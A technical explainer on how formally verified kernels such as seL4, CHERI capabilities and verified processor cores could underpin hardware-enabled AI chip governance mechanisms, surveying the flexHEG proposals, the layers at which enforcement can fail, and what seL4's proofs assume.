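# Formally verified kernels and processor cores for AI chip governance

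## The layers between a usage rule and the silicon that enforces it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or circuit behaves as its specification requires. Engineers have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers and processor cores, usually in systems where a single error could cause serious harm, such as aircraft and medical devices. It could also be used in AI governance. Developers train and run the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators, and some researchers want to build usage limits into these chips.

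One such limit is offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computing work, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new one. A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would put a separate, auditable processor beside the accelerator to check many kinds of rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls this the guarantee processor. Under either scheme, whoever holds the chip may have a strong reason to keep it running and can search the enforcement mechanism for a single mistake.

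### One rule, one store instruction

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a minimal form of licensing. Each licence specifies one chip and a number of clock cycles, 10^15 in the sample licence. The chip's firmware, the low-level code that manages the device, adds that number to a meter and counts it down as the chip runs. The chip halts when the meter reaches zero. An accelerator running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up the sample licence in just under eight days.

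A still smaller program is enough to show where enforcement can fail. It counts up instead of down: it reads a usage counter, compares the reading with the licensed limit and, once usage reaches the limit, stores 0 in the hardware register that lets the AI chip run. In the programming language C the core of it could look like this:

```c
if (*usage_count >= licensed_limit)
    *run_enable = 0;
```

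The names with asterisks refer to addresses. Processors commonly present the registers of attached devices as memory locations, so a program can control a device with an ordinary store to the right address. Seven layers lie between the second line of the program and a halted chip.

| Layer | What it is | The store at this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The text a programmer writes | `*run_enable = 0;` |
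| Compiled binary | The machine instructions a compiler makes from the source | `sw zero, 0(a0)`, or the number 0x00052023 |
| Operating-system kernel | The privileged software that controls memory and devices | A page-table entry that lets this program write to the register's address |
| Instruction set architecture (ISA) | The specification of what each machine instruction does | "Write these 32 bits to that address" |
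| Register-transfer level (RTL) | The description of the processor's registers and logic, cycle by cycle | An address and a value moving through the processor over several cycles |
| Gate netlist | The network of logic gates that design software generates from the RTL | Gates switching between 0 and 1 |
| Manufactured silicon | The physical chip | Voltages, ending in one cell that goes low |

The `sw` ("store word") instruction in the table comes from RISC-V, an open-standard ISA that anyone may implement and that several of the verified processors use.

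### What can go wrong on the way down

Suppose the programmer gives the counter 32 bits in the source code. It then returns to 0 after about 4.3 billion cycles and never gets near 10^15, so the chip runs forever even though the comparison and the store are both correct. The program would still pass every test that used a small limit.

A compiler can break a correct program even when the compiler has no bugs. C compilers may assume that ordinary memory changes only when the program changes it. Unless the programmer marks the counter as volatile, the compiler may read it once and keep comparing that old value with the limit. Compilers also have bugs, and they can be malicious in ways that reading their source code would not expose. In *The seL4 Microkernel*, Heiser (2025) recalls an attack from Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, in which a compiler inserts a back door into the operating system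 and inserts the same trick into any new compiler it compiles.

The kernel runs in a privileged mode of the processor with direct control of the hardware. It has to let the licensing program write to the enable register, keep every other program away from that register, and give the licensing program time to run. A bug anywhere in privileged code can undo this. Heiser estimates that the Linux kernel has about 20 million lines of code and probably tens of thousands of bugs. A microkernel needs only about ten thousand lines because it runs little in privileged mode beyond the code that isolates programs and lets them communicate.

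Firmware can run at an even higher privilege level. *RISCover* (Thomas, García Arribas et al., 2025) ran the same short instruction sequences on eight commercial RISC-V processors and looked for differences in the results. On one board, the BeagleV Fire, a firmware bug made some misaligned stores of 0 write −1 instead. A store is misaligned when its address is not a multiple of the data size. Device registers normally sit at aligned addresses, so the bug would not have affected the licensing program. If it had, a store of 0 meant to switch a device off would have turned on every bit in the register, because −1 in binary is all ones.

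The ISA is the contract between software and processor, which programmers rely on and hardware designers implement. An ISA can itself be flawed, and Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues point out in *Rigorous engineering for hardware security* that every processor conforming to a flawed ISA inherits the flaw. An ISA also deliberately leaves some things unspecified, including timing. It specifies what a store instruction does, but not how many cycles pass before the store takes effect at the accelerator.

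Widely used processor designs often break the contract at the RTL. Jia, You and colleagues (2026), in *VSpector*, used language models to compare two open-source RISC-V processors, CVA6 and XiangShan, with the written specification rule by rule, then checked the suspected bugs by hand. They confirmed 73 bugs, 42 of them new. A leading fuzzer, a tool that tests processors with generated programs, found none of the 42 in 24 hours on each design. One of the XiangShan bugs affects the instruction that discards old address translations for virtual machines. If software sets either of two bits that the processor should ignore, the old translations stay in place. A virtual machine that had lost permission to write to the enable register might then still be able to write to it.

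*GoldenFuzz* (2025) reports that CVA6 does not follow the byte-order setting for certain memory instructions, including the store instruction `sw`. A 0 has the same bytes in either order, so storing 0 to halt the chip would still work, but later storing 1 to restart it under a new licence could put the 1 in the wrong byte.

Design software then turns the RTL into a gate netlist, much as a compiler turns source code into a binary, and can introduce errors in the process. Thomas and colleagues note that reading the RTL cannot reveal these errors. They also found that the C910 processor differs in silicon from the source its maker published, so an auditor who studied only the source would have missed the differences.

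Their most serious discovery was a flaw in finished chips, which they named GhostWrite. On the C910 and the related C920, it lets an unprivileged program write bytes of its choice to physical memory, including the registers of attached devices. On such a chip, any program could store a 1 in the enable register, and even a perfect kernel could not stop it. Linux now works around the flaw by switching off the processor's vector instructions, because once a chip has been made, engineers can usually only disable the faulty feature.

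An attacker can also target the silicon directly. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, lists voltage and laser glitching, which disturb a circuit at the moment of a check, the editing of circuits with ion beams, and back doors added in design or manufacture. The paper suggests taking apart and imaging a sample of the finished chips to look for back doors. Its main proposal is to replace the licensing program with thousands of small circuits, each of which has its own usage allowance and halts part of the chip when that allowance reaches 0. Enforcement then no longer depends on the compiler or the kernel, but it still depends on the RTL, the netlist and the silicon. The rule is also hard to change after manufacture, which is one reason to want a programmable guarantee processor.

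### Proof by refinement

Testing can find faults at any of these layers but cannot show that none are left. A proof can show this for every input, provided that the program and the requirement are both expressed mathematically. In a machine-checked proof, a computer checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. Kernel proofs most often establish functional correctness, meaning that the implementation does only what its specification allows.

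The usual method is a refinement proof, which compares a detailed system with a simpler one. Take a specification with two states, Running and Stopped. A running chip may keep running or stop. A stopped chip must stay stopped, if one ignores licence renewals. The implementation has three states:

- Under: usage is below the limit and the register holds 1.
- Over: usage has reached the limit, but the program has not yet stored the 0.
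- Off: the register holds 0.

To connect the two, match Under and Over with Running, and Off with Stopped. Then check each step that the implementation can take.

| Implementation step | Matching specification step | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Under → Under | Running → Running | Yes |
| Under → Over | Running → Running | Yes |
| Over → Off | Running → Stopped | Yes |
| Off → Off | Stopped → Stopped | Yes |

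If α is the matching, every implementation step c → c′ must give a specification step α(c) → α(c′). The starting states also match, so by induction every run of the implementation corresponds to a run that the specification allows. If some other program could write a 1 to the register, the implementation would gain the step Off → Under, which matches Stopped → Running. The proof would fail at that step because the specification has no step from Stopped to Running.

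If the toy program is broken and never stores the 0, the chip stays in Over forever, but the refinement proof still succeeds because each step matches Running → Running. Refinement requires only that the implementation's behaviours be a subset of the permitted ones, and this specification permits a chip to run forever. Adding a separate "limit reached" state to the specification, with Stopped as its only exit, makes the proof fail for the broken program.

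Refinement proofs also chain. If the binary refines the C code, and the C code refines the specification, then the binary refines the specification. The chain holds only if both proofs use the same mathematical model of the C code. Heiser notes that they do for seL4, a microkernel whose developers finished the first refinement proof for a kernel's source code in 2009. The same condition applies between software and hardware. A software proof relies on a model of the ISA, and a hardware proof shows that the RTL obeys a model of the ISA. If the two models differ, there is a gap between the proofs.

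### Theorem provers and model checkers

Two kinds of tool produce most of these proofs. With an interactive theorem prover, such as Isabelle/HOL, a person supplies the argument, and the software checks it and fills in routine steps. One argument can cover any number of states. For example, a proof about a counter with value n holds for every n. Writing these proofs takes a lot of labour, and the original seL4 proof ran to 200,000 lines.

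A model checker needs much less help. *Formal Verification of Capability-Safety in the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Rosemeyer, 2025) describes model checking as an exhaustive search through the reachable states of a finite system, which ends in either a proof or a counterexample. On the faulty version of the toy, a model checker would return the path Under, Over, Off, Under, which would show an engineer at once what had happened. The difficulty is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a single 64-bit counter already has about 1.8 × 10^19 values. Modern tools therefore handle whole sets of states as logical formulas. Many also search only to a fixed depth, which is good for finding bugs but does not by itself prove there are none. A search 100 cycles deep would never reach the point where the 32-bit counter wraps, after 4.3 billion cycles. A technique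 called k-induction can often remove the limit on depth.

seL4's proofs assume that the software checking them is correct. Heiser considers this the least worrying of their assumptions, because a small core of Isabelle (a few tens of thousands of lines) checks every proof and has already checked a great many. The automatic solvers that help connect seL4's C code to its binary offer somewhat less assurance, according to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*.

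### What sits above and below a proof

A proof can show that an implementation meets its specification, but not that the specification is what people wanted. The toy's first specification was precise, yet it did not rule out a program that did nothing. Proving further properties of a specification helps, because a short statement such as "no program without permission can change this register" is easier to judge than a full description of a kernel, but someone still has to read that statement and agree with it.

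The lower end consists of trusted assumptions, which a proof takes as true without proving them. For seL4 they include correct hardware, correct start-up code and well-behaved devices. The assumption about devices matters for accelerators because they commonly use direct memory access, which lets them read and write memory without passing through the processor's own checks. A team can move the assumptions down by proving another layer, but the lowest one is always physical, such as the assumption that no cosmic ray will flip a bit after it is stored.

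There is some evidence on how much the boundary matters. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that the developers have found no functional-correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code around it, including the start-up code. The list of assumptions is the obvious place for an attacker to start.

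A proof also holds only for a verified configuration, the exact combination of features, platform and settings that it covers. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists a 64-bit RISC-V version for one platform, the HiFive, with proofs of functional correctness and two security properties that apply when floating point and hypervisor mode are turned off. The 64-bit x86 version has a proof of functional correctness only. None of the listed configurations covers kernel start-up or the hardware that restricts devices' access to memory, and if a second processor core is turned on, the proof no longer applies. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not by itself give someone a verified kernel.

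### Two things called a capability

The word "capability" has different but easily confused meanings in work on verified kernels and work on secure processors. In both, a capability is a token that refers to something and carries rights to use it, but they differ in who keeps the token and what checks it.

The seL4 kernel stores capabilities in a table that programs cannot access directly. The system's designer lets the licensing program write to the enable register by giving it a capability for the frame, or block of physical memory, that contains the register's address. The kernel checks the capability when it maps the frame into the program's address space, and after that the processor's memory-management unit checks each write. The smallest frame is typically 4,096 bytes, so the program can also write to any other register in the same block.

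A CHERI capability is a pointer that the processor protects. CHERI, a set of ISA extensions from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, attaches bounds and permissions to each address, plus a hidden one-bit tag that marks the pointer as genuine. The processor checks all of them at every load and store. Instructions can narrow a capability but never widen it, and overwriting one with ordinary data clears the tag. The pointer `run_enable` could therefore cover only the register's four bytes, and the program could not make that pointer from a bare number. *CHERI-seL4* (Almatary and Watson, 2024) explains that the operating system or the loader has to create capabilities for device registers.

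seL4 and CHERI capabilities stop different mistakes. If a bug made the licensing program write past the end of an array and over its own copy of the limit, seL4 would allow the write because the memory belongs to the program. CHERI would stop it, provided the array's pointer had the right bounds. The two also need different proofs, because seL4 capabilities are implemented in the kernel's code, while CHERI capabilities are defined by the ISA and implemented in the RTL.

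*Experience of running hybrid CHERI userspace on seL4* (2023) reports that developers who ported seL4 to Morello, Arm's prototype CHERI processor, considered mapping between seL4 and CHERI capabilities but decided against it. A system can use both, with seL4 separating programs from one another and CHERI protecting memory inside each program. The University of Cambridge's *CHERI-seL4* project does this on RISC-V and Morello, but the combined kernel is experimental and not yet formally verified.

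## What chip governance proposals require of the enforcing processor

The toy licensing program reads one counter and writes to one register. A real guarantee processor would have to do much more, as described in three reports for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency in April 2025. The overview report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes that each AI chip, or small group of chips, share a tamper-protected enclosure with a guarantee processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. If sensors detect a break-in, the device wipes its secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. This response runs on separate circuits, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

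In the mildest configuration, the processor only signs statements about how the chip has run, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, and the owner decides who sees them. In stricter configurations, the processor enforces rules by blocking the chip.

### What the processor sees and how it blocks the chip

Petrie and Aarne's report on the engineering lists five things the processor might observe: the accelerator's memory, the instructions sent to it, its network traffic, its performance counters and its power use. The accelerator supplies its own counter readings, so a compromised one could report false values. Power use is hard to falsify without altering the hardware, but it gives only a rough idea of what the chip is computing.

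The interlock, a component on the chip's main data path, is meant to reduce this dependence on the accelerator. If all instructions and data have to pass through it, the guarantee processor can treat the accelerator as a black box. The processor stops the chip by withholding the instructions or data the chip needs next. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report on the same idea, also suggests throttling the chip's power.

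Encryption extends this control from one chip to a cluster. Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will send data to which. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its chip's partners, or requests approval for them from an outside authority. It then generates a random session key, sends an encrypted copy to each approved partner, and loads the key into the hardware that encrypts outgoing traffic. Chips that were not approved cannot decrypt this traffic, so the processors can restrict a training run to a fixed set of chips without analyzing the computation.

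Capping the computing that goes into a model requires more detail, because the interlocks have to count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training, on every chip that contributed. Petrie and Aarne propose that each interlock keep a log with a separate entry for each chip and attach the log to all the data it sends. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own log and keeps the higher number where both logs have an entry for the same chip.

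Keeping a separate log entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, the log has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to 3,000. If the next operation would take the sum over the limit, the guarantee processor blocks it.

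For a cluster of a million chips, the log is about 30 megabytes. The processor therefore has to parse large messages from other machines, and such code is a common source of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Petrie and Aarne give buffer overflows as their first example of an attack on the firmware.

### Where the processor could sit

The proposals consider several locations, including parts that servers already have.

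| Location | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip die | Direct access to the chip's state, through signals that are hard to tamper with | Needs the chip designer's help, and outsiders may struggle to audit it |
| High-bandwidth memory | Direct access to model weights and other working data | Current memory stacks have little or no programmable logic |
| Network card | Sits on the path between servers and often has processors and encryption hardware already | Must keep up with all the traffic |
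| Server management module | Easy to replace, and already has access to power readings | Sits off the main data path, so an attacker can fake its data more easily |
| Separate chip | Easier to audit, and reusable with different accelerators | Someone could divert accelerators before the processor goes in, or disconnect it later |

For the first option, new firmware might repurpose the control processors already in NVIDIA's chips. For developers outside the chip companies, Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place to implement enforcement.

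However, an interlock on the network card would miss data that moves between accelerators over NVLink, the dedicated connections among the 72 accelerators in an NVIDIA NVL72 rack. The network cards carry the traffic between racks. The card can also read an accelerator's memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to fake those reads.

An interlock closer to the die would monitor more of the chip's data traffic, but it would have to work faster. On NVIDIA's H100, an older accelerator, data moves at about 128 gigabytes per second on the route to the wider network, 900 over NVLink, and 3,000 between the chip and its memory.

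### Updates, the clock and start-up

Rules for AI will change, so the processor has to accept new firmware, but only if it is authorized. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, an update needs signatures from at least k of n approved parties. The processor computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the new firmware. It checks each signature against the hash and the list of approved signers, ignores duplicates, and accepts the update if at least k signatures are valid. Changing a parameter within a preset range could take fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. An update can also change the list of signers or the value of k, so one bad update could give someone else control of all later updates.

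An owner who dislikes a new rule might not install it, so the scheme ties updates to licences. Each licence names the oldest firmware version it permits, and the processor blocks the chip if the licence has run out or the firmware is too old. The 2025 overview by Petrie and colleagues gives three months as an example of how often a device might have to update. David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, developed the original flexHEG concept. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, he suggests that new policies might reach the chips every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency.

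Licences that expire need a clock that the owner cannot turn back. Counting the chip's cycles is simpler, but it would let an owner secretly save up usage time by leaving the chip idle. The 2024 design calls for a real-time clock and relies on the secure processor's battery power and tamper sensors to protect it. In a kernel proof, such a clock would be a device that is assumed to work.

The processor also needs secure boot, so that it starts only firmware with a valid signature, and rollback protection, so that it rejects versions older than the one recorded in secure memory. Without rollback protection, an owner could reinstall an old version that has a valid signature and a known bug. Voltage glitching during the signature check can make the processor accept an invalid signature. Kernel proofs don't rule out these attacks, because they assume the start-up code is correct.

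Frequent updates also complicate proofs, because a proof covers one version of the code. If the rules change every three months, or every ten minutes, a team would have to either redo the proof each time or keep the rules separate from the verified code. A microkernel makes the second option possible, because the kernel and its proof could stay the same while the rule-checking program above it changed. The kernel could also isolate the signing keys from bugs in that program. This argument is an inference from the update schedule and does not appear in the reports.

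Petrie and Aarne consider a fallback set of rules that no update can revoke, perhaps one that lets the chip run at reduced speed, to stop a government from using updates to shut down other people's chips. They see a major downside in that nobody could fix a vulnerability in the fallback version without the owner's cooperation. A proof would be more valuable for the fallback code than for any other part of the firmware, since the developers have only one chance to get it right.

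### Lockstep, encryption and computing power

Petrie and Aarne ask for a processor that can run in lockstep, with two or more cores executing the same instructions and a circuit comparing their results. Lockstep catches a voltage glitch that disturbs only one core, but not a design bug, because identical cores have the same bug. The cores look like a single processor to the software, so lockstep need not invalidate a kernel proof that covers only one core. However, the comparison circuit is additional hardware to verify or trust.

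The cores could also come from different manufacturers, which would make it harder for any one manufacturer to hide a back door. The 2024 report raises the possibility of three reprogrammable chips that vote on each decision. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a version in which rival blocs of countries each build their own chip to a shared specification, and the device locks if the chips disagree. The specification would have to be extremely precise, because wherever it left a behaviour open, two correct chips could give different answers and lock a device that complied with the rules.

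Two other requirements concern speed. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell, the NVIDIA chip in the NVL72, though they say less could be workable. A Blackwell has 192 main computing units, so a processor that fast could double-check the work of one of them. For the network-card design, they also want hardware that encrypts and authenticates 800 gigabits of traffic per second using AES-GCM, a standard method.

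By rough arithmetic, a small core falls far short of these figures. Petrie and Aarne put the H100 at about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second. Even 1/192 of that, without allowing for the Blackwell's greater speed, is about 10^13. A simple core that completes one operation per cycle at 1 gigahertz performs 10^9 a second, so it is about 10,000 times too slow. Encryption needs nearly as much computation. At the reports' estimate of 75 operations per byte, encrypting 800 gigabits a second would take 7.5 × 10^12 operations a second, which would fully occupy 7,500 such cores.

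Designers make cores faster by adding caches, running instructions out of order and guessing which instructions will come next. Each technique multiplies the states that a proof has to cover, so the easiest cores to verify are also the slowest. No single core could be fast enough for the jobs that chip governance proposals require and simple enough to prove correct with much confidence.

The obvious solution is to have a small core make the decisions and other hardware do the heavy computation. Petrie and Aarne allow the processor to control an external AES-GCM encryption engine instead of containing one, provided that the control is secure and trustworthy. The small core would choose the keys and approve the communication partners, and the engine would process the data.

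Everyone must then trust the engine too. AES-GCM needs a new number, called a nonce, for each message under a given key, and reusing a nonce can let an attacker work out secret key material. An engine that restarted its nonce count after a power cut but kept the same key could expose the traffic even if the kernel and the core had no flaws. Another scheme authenticates only a random sample of the traffic, which takes far less computing but leaves the data readable and gives an attacker some chance of altering a block unnoticed.

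Double-checking the accelerator's work is easier to scale down to a slower processor. If the processor recomputes a random fraction p of the results and the owner has falsified k of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1/192, an owner who falsified 1,000 results would be caught 99.5 percent of the time. A processor 1,000 times slower would catch the same owner only about 0.5 percent of the time, but would catch an owner who falsified a million results 99.5 percent of the time. A small core could therefore detect large-scale cheating, as long as the owner could neither predict which results it would check nor feed it false data.

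The processor also needs enough storage for months of logs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a detailed record of one accelerator's work takes 10 kilobytes a second, which would come to about 78 gigabytes over three months. Their requirements allow most of the log to go into ordinary, untrusted storage, while a small secure memory holds what the processor needs to detect any changes. A faulty storage driver could still lose the log, but it could not alter it undetected.

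### How far the proposals commit to formal verification

US legislation would not require verified hardware. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism for exported AI chips that can show whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic on-site audits alone could satisfy the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), but they had not released the final text by 4 December.

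The flexHEG reports call for more than this, but they do not require formal verification either. In the 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues say that the processor should have no flaws or debugging logic that an attacker could exploit, and a footnote adds, "Formal verification may be useful here." A table in the same report lists it with bug bounties and red-teaming (attacks by friendly experts) as a way to help find flaws, which is a weaker role than proving that there are none.

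Petrie and Aarne do not include formal verification in their 2025 list of features for the processor. They mention it only in passing, for example when noting that NVIDIA appears to have verified the security logic on some of its control processors.

Davidad's original vision was stricter, calling for a device with no software bugs that nobody could physically tamper with. In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues judge key parts of this vision likely infeasible for early versions, partly because nobody could justify so much trust in a technology before it had seen wide use. They expect early devices to need occasional physical inspections. A machine-checked proof would partly answer their objection by giving people a reason to trust the software that does not depend on years of use, but it would not show that the enclosure resists tampering.

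The reports name existing designs to build on. Petrie and Aarne suggest starting with a survey of open-source designs "such as OpenTitan". OpenTitan is a root of trust, a small secure chip that checks a computer's firmware as it starts. The overview recommends extending OpenTitan or Caliptra, a similar design for data-centre chips, and urges companies to open-source their own modules, such as the GPU System Processor on NVIDIA's chips.

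seL4 appears in the third report. Aarne and Petrie list OpenTitan, seL4 and Caliptra as promising examples of open-source projects and say that they might be used directly in a flexHEG design. They also expect firmware, software and the processor's logical design to be especially suitable for checking after the fact, and physical defences to be much less so.

Aarne and Petrie worry that even an open design could contain a weakness that somebody planted at the start. Their examples include Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard for generating random numbers that many people suspect the National Security Agency of weakening on purpose. A proof of functional correctness would not have helped, because the suspected back door was in the standard itself. They propose having experts from rival countries justify every design choice to one another.

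Davidad also mentions seL4, but for a different purpose. In an aside at the start of the talk, Davidad cites HACMS, a US military research programme of the 2010s, as evidence that software without exploitable bugs is possible. Much development work remains, and Davidad gives the example of adding NVIDIA's drivers to seL4 and verifying them. Davidad later specifies flexHEG itself without naming a kernel or a core.

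The published proposals include OpenTitan and seL4 only as possible starting points, and do not specify which configuration of seL4 would run on which processor. The two would not work together as they stand, because OpenTitan's core, Ibex, lacks the memory-management unit that seL4 uses to keep programs apart.

The reports do not list CHERI, verified compilers or other verified kernels as candidate components, so the case for them has to be inferred from the requirements. For instance, CHERI's bounds checks would suit a processor that must parse messages from machines whose owners may be trying to break it. A verified compiler would help parties who do not trust one another agree that the binary on the chip matches the source code they all reviewed.

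## The seL4 microkernel

seL4, the only verified kernel that the flexHEG reports name, comes from Trustworthy Systems, a research group now at UNSW Sydney. The group finished the proof of its source code on 29 July 2009 by removing the last "sorry" from it. In Isabelle, "sorry" marks a step that nobody has proved yet.

The kernel runs threads, separates their memory, passes messages and signals between them, delivers interrupts and limits how much processor time a thread can use. It has no file system, no networking and no drivers for most devices. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Nearly everything a guarantee processor does would therefore run as ordinary programs on top of the kernel, and the first design decision is how to divide the work among them.

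### Separating the rule checker from the network

When seL4 starts, it keeps a fixed amount of memory for itself and gives the first program capabilities for the rest. That program can turn free memory into kernel objects, such as page tables, threads or message channels, or into frames for ordinary data. It can give another program a copy of the capability for any of these, with the same rights or fewer, and revoke the copy later. Because programs supply the memory for every kernel object, a hostile program cannot starve the others by making the kernel run out of memory.

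One way to divide a guarantee processor would be the following.

| Program | What it can use | What it has no capability for |
|---|---|---|
| Network stack | The network card and a buffer for incoming messages | The enable register, the signing key, firmware storage |
| Rule checker | The usage counter, the enable register and a read-only view of incoming messages | The network card, the signing key, firmware storage |
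| Key service | The signing key and a channel from the rule checker | The network card, the enable register, firmware storage |
| Update service | Firmware storage and a read-only view of incoming messages | The network card, the enable register, the signing key |

If a malformed packet lets an attacker take over the network stack, the attacker's code can drop messages or invent new ones, but the processor's memory-management unit blocks it from writing to the enable register. The code also cannot make itself a capability for the register, because a program can only create capabilities from memory it already holds, copy the ones it has, or receive them from another program. If the attacker blocks new licences from arriving, the old licence runs out and the chip halts, which hurts only the owner.

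The kernel does not check the contents of messages, so the rule checker still has to verify the signature on every licence. The logs of computing work that chips attach to their data are harder to handle. Isolating the code that parses them in a separate program protects the enable register, but an attacker who took over the parser could still report too low a total, and the rule checker would let the chip continue. Every program that supplies a number for the decision therefore has to be correct too.

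Capabilities also prevent confused deputy attacks. For example, the rule checker might ask the key service to write a signature at an address that belongs to another program. An operating system that checks only who is writing would allow the write if the key service had access to that address. On seL4, the key service can require the caller to supply a capability for the destination, and the caller cannot supply one it does not have. Heiser notes that mainstream operating systems and all other verified kernels use access-control lists, which leave them open to this attack.

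Trustworthy Systems' *TS News* (2025) announced a proof-of-concept firewall in which each module runs in its own address space. The firewall uses the Microkit, a tool in which a designer lists a system's programs and the channels between them in advance. A fixed list suits a guarantee processor because its programs are known before it ships, even if each update changes their contents.

### From the specification to the C code

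seL4's functional correctness proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification gives the result of each kernel call without explaining how the kernel achieves it. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The C code adds pointers, bytes and the layout of memory.

The scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows the difference. In the original abstract specification, it could pick any thread that was ready to run. The executable specification searches a set of queues in order of priority. The C code does the same search with arrays and linked lists. If B(X) stands for all the behaviours that a description X allows, the two refinement proofs together establish:

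B(C code) ⊆ B(executable specification) ⊆ B(abstract specification)

Each proof matches the states of two descriptions and checks every step, as with the toy licensing program. On a single core, a kernel call runs to its end, or to one of a few planned stopping points, before anything else can run, so the proof can treat it as one step. With two cores, a call on one core could change data while a call on the other is still using it.

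Most such steps need extra facts about the state. Deleting an object safely, for example, requires the kernel's records to list every capability that refers to it. The developers therefore proved many invariants, which are properties that hold at the start and remain true after every kernel call. The result also rules out whole classes of ordinary bugs in the verified code, including buffer overflows and null pointer dereferences.

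A reply on the project's forum, *Which code is verified?*, explains why the developers could not leave difficult functions out of the proof unnoticed. The developers list the kernel's entry points by hand, and the prover then follows every function that those entry points call. The whole proof fails unless each of these functions has either a proof or an explicit assumption.

The two refinements can take very different amounts of time. seL4 has a newer version for real-time work, called MCS (mixed-criticality systems). Heiser (2022), in *The seL4 Report*, dates the first of its two refinements to January 2022. The second, down to the C code, took until 29 June 2026, according to Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification. The MCS proofs also exposed a number of the problems fixed in seL4 16.0.0, according to the release notes in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4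 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026).

### Integrity and confidentiality

A correct kernel could still be insecure if its specification let any program write anywhere. Two further theorems address this, both starting from a policy, P, which groups programs and objects and lists what each group may do to the others.

The integrity theorem covers changes. Let σ be the state of the system before a step, σ′ the state afterwards, and s the program that is running. If the capabilities in σ comply with P, then for every object x:

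σ′(x) ≠ σ(x) ⟹ P lets s change x

The capabilities in σ′ still comply with P, so the same argument applies to every later step. In the example, x might be the memory where the rule checker keeps the licensed limit. The policy does not let the network stack change that memory, so no sequence of kernel calls by the network stack can change it. No sequence of calls can give the network stack a capability for the enable register either.

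The theorem protects only what the policy separates. If the designer gave the update service write access to the rule checker's memory so that it could install new rules while the system runs, the theorem would not protect the rule checker from the update service. In the design above, the update service writes only to storage, and new rules take effect at the next start. This keeps the two components separate while the system runs, but the start-up code then has to check the new firmware.

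The confidentiality theorem compares two runs. Write σ₁ ~d σ₂ if two states look identical to a domain d, a group of programs that the scheduler runs together in its own time slots. If the policy lets no information flow into d, and both runs take the same step, then:

σ₁ ~d σ₂ ⟹ σ₁′ ~d σ₂′

Suppose the two states differ only in the signing key, and d contains the network stack. Whatever the key service does with the key, the network stack can observe only the same data in both runs, so it cannot obtain any bit of the key. If the policy allows another domain to send information to d, the theorem also requires that domain to look the same in both states.

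Refinement alone would not guarantee that the C code preserves the specification's confidentiality. Suppose the specification allowed the scheduler to run either of two waiting threads. An implementation that ran the first thread when a bit of a secret key was 0, and the second when it was 1, would satisfy the specification but still leak the bit. The seL4 team had to remove such choices from the specification before it could prove confidentiality for the code.

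The seL4 Foundation stresses that confidentiality holds between domains, not between arbitrary threads. The key service would therefore need to run in a different domain from the network stack. Until 2026, developers had to fix the domains' time slots when they compiled the kernel. Proofcraft has since added and verified a way to load schedules at run time, so a system can, for example, use long slots during start-up and short ones afterwards.

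Fixed time slots delay enforcement slightly. If the network's domain ran for 10 milliseconds at a time, the rule checker could stop the chip up to 10 milliseconds late. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, the chip could run up to 15 million extra cycles, or about one part in 67 million of the sample licence.

Both theorems need a starting state that complies with the policy. seL4's developers describe the intended distribution of capabilities in a language called capDL, and an initialiser program sets up the system to match. The initialiser has its own proof, but the Foundation lists that proof for only one 32-bit Arm configuration. For systems built with the Microkit, *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* (Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues, 2024) reports an automated check of the translation from the designer's description to capDL. On a RISC-V guarantee processor, people would still have to trust the step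 from capDL to the running system.

### What the proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation publishes the trusted assumptions behind all of this.

| Assumption | What the proofs take as true |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The processor matches the formal model, runs within its operating limits and has not been tampered with |
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
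| Start-up code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a consistent first state |
| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly, and they do not affect what the kernel does |
| Virtual memory | The developers identified every condition that the kernel's own memory accesses must meet |
| Direct memory access | Devices that can read and write memory by themselves are absent or well behaved |
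| Information channels | The hardware model includes every channel through which a secret could leak (confidentiality only) |
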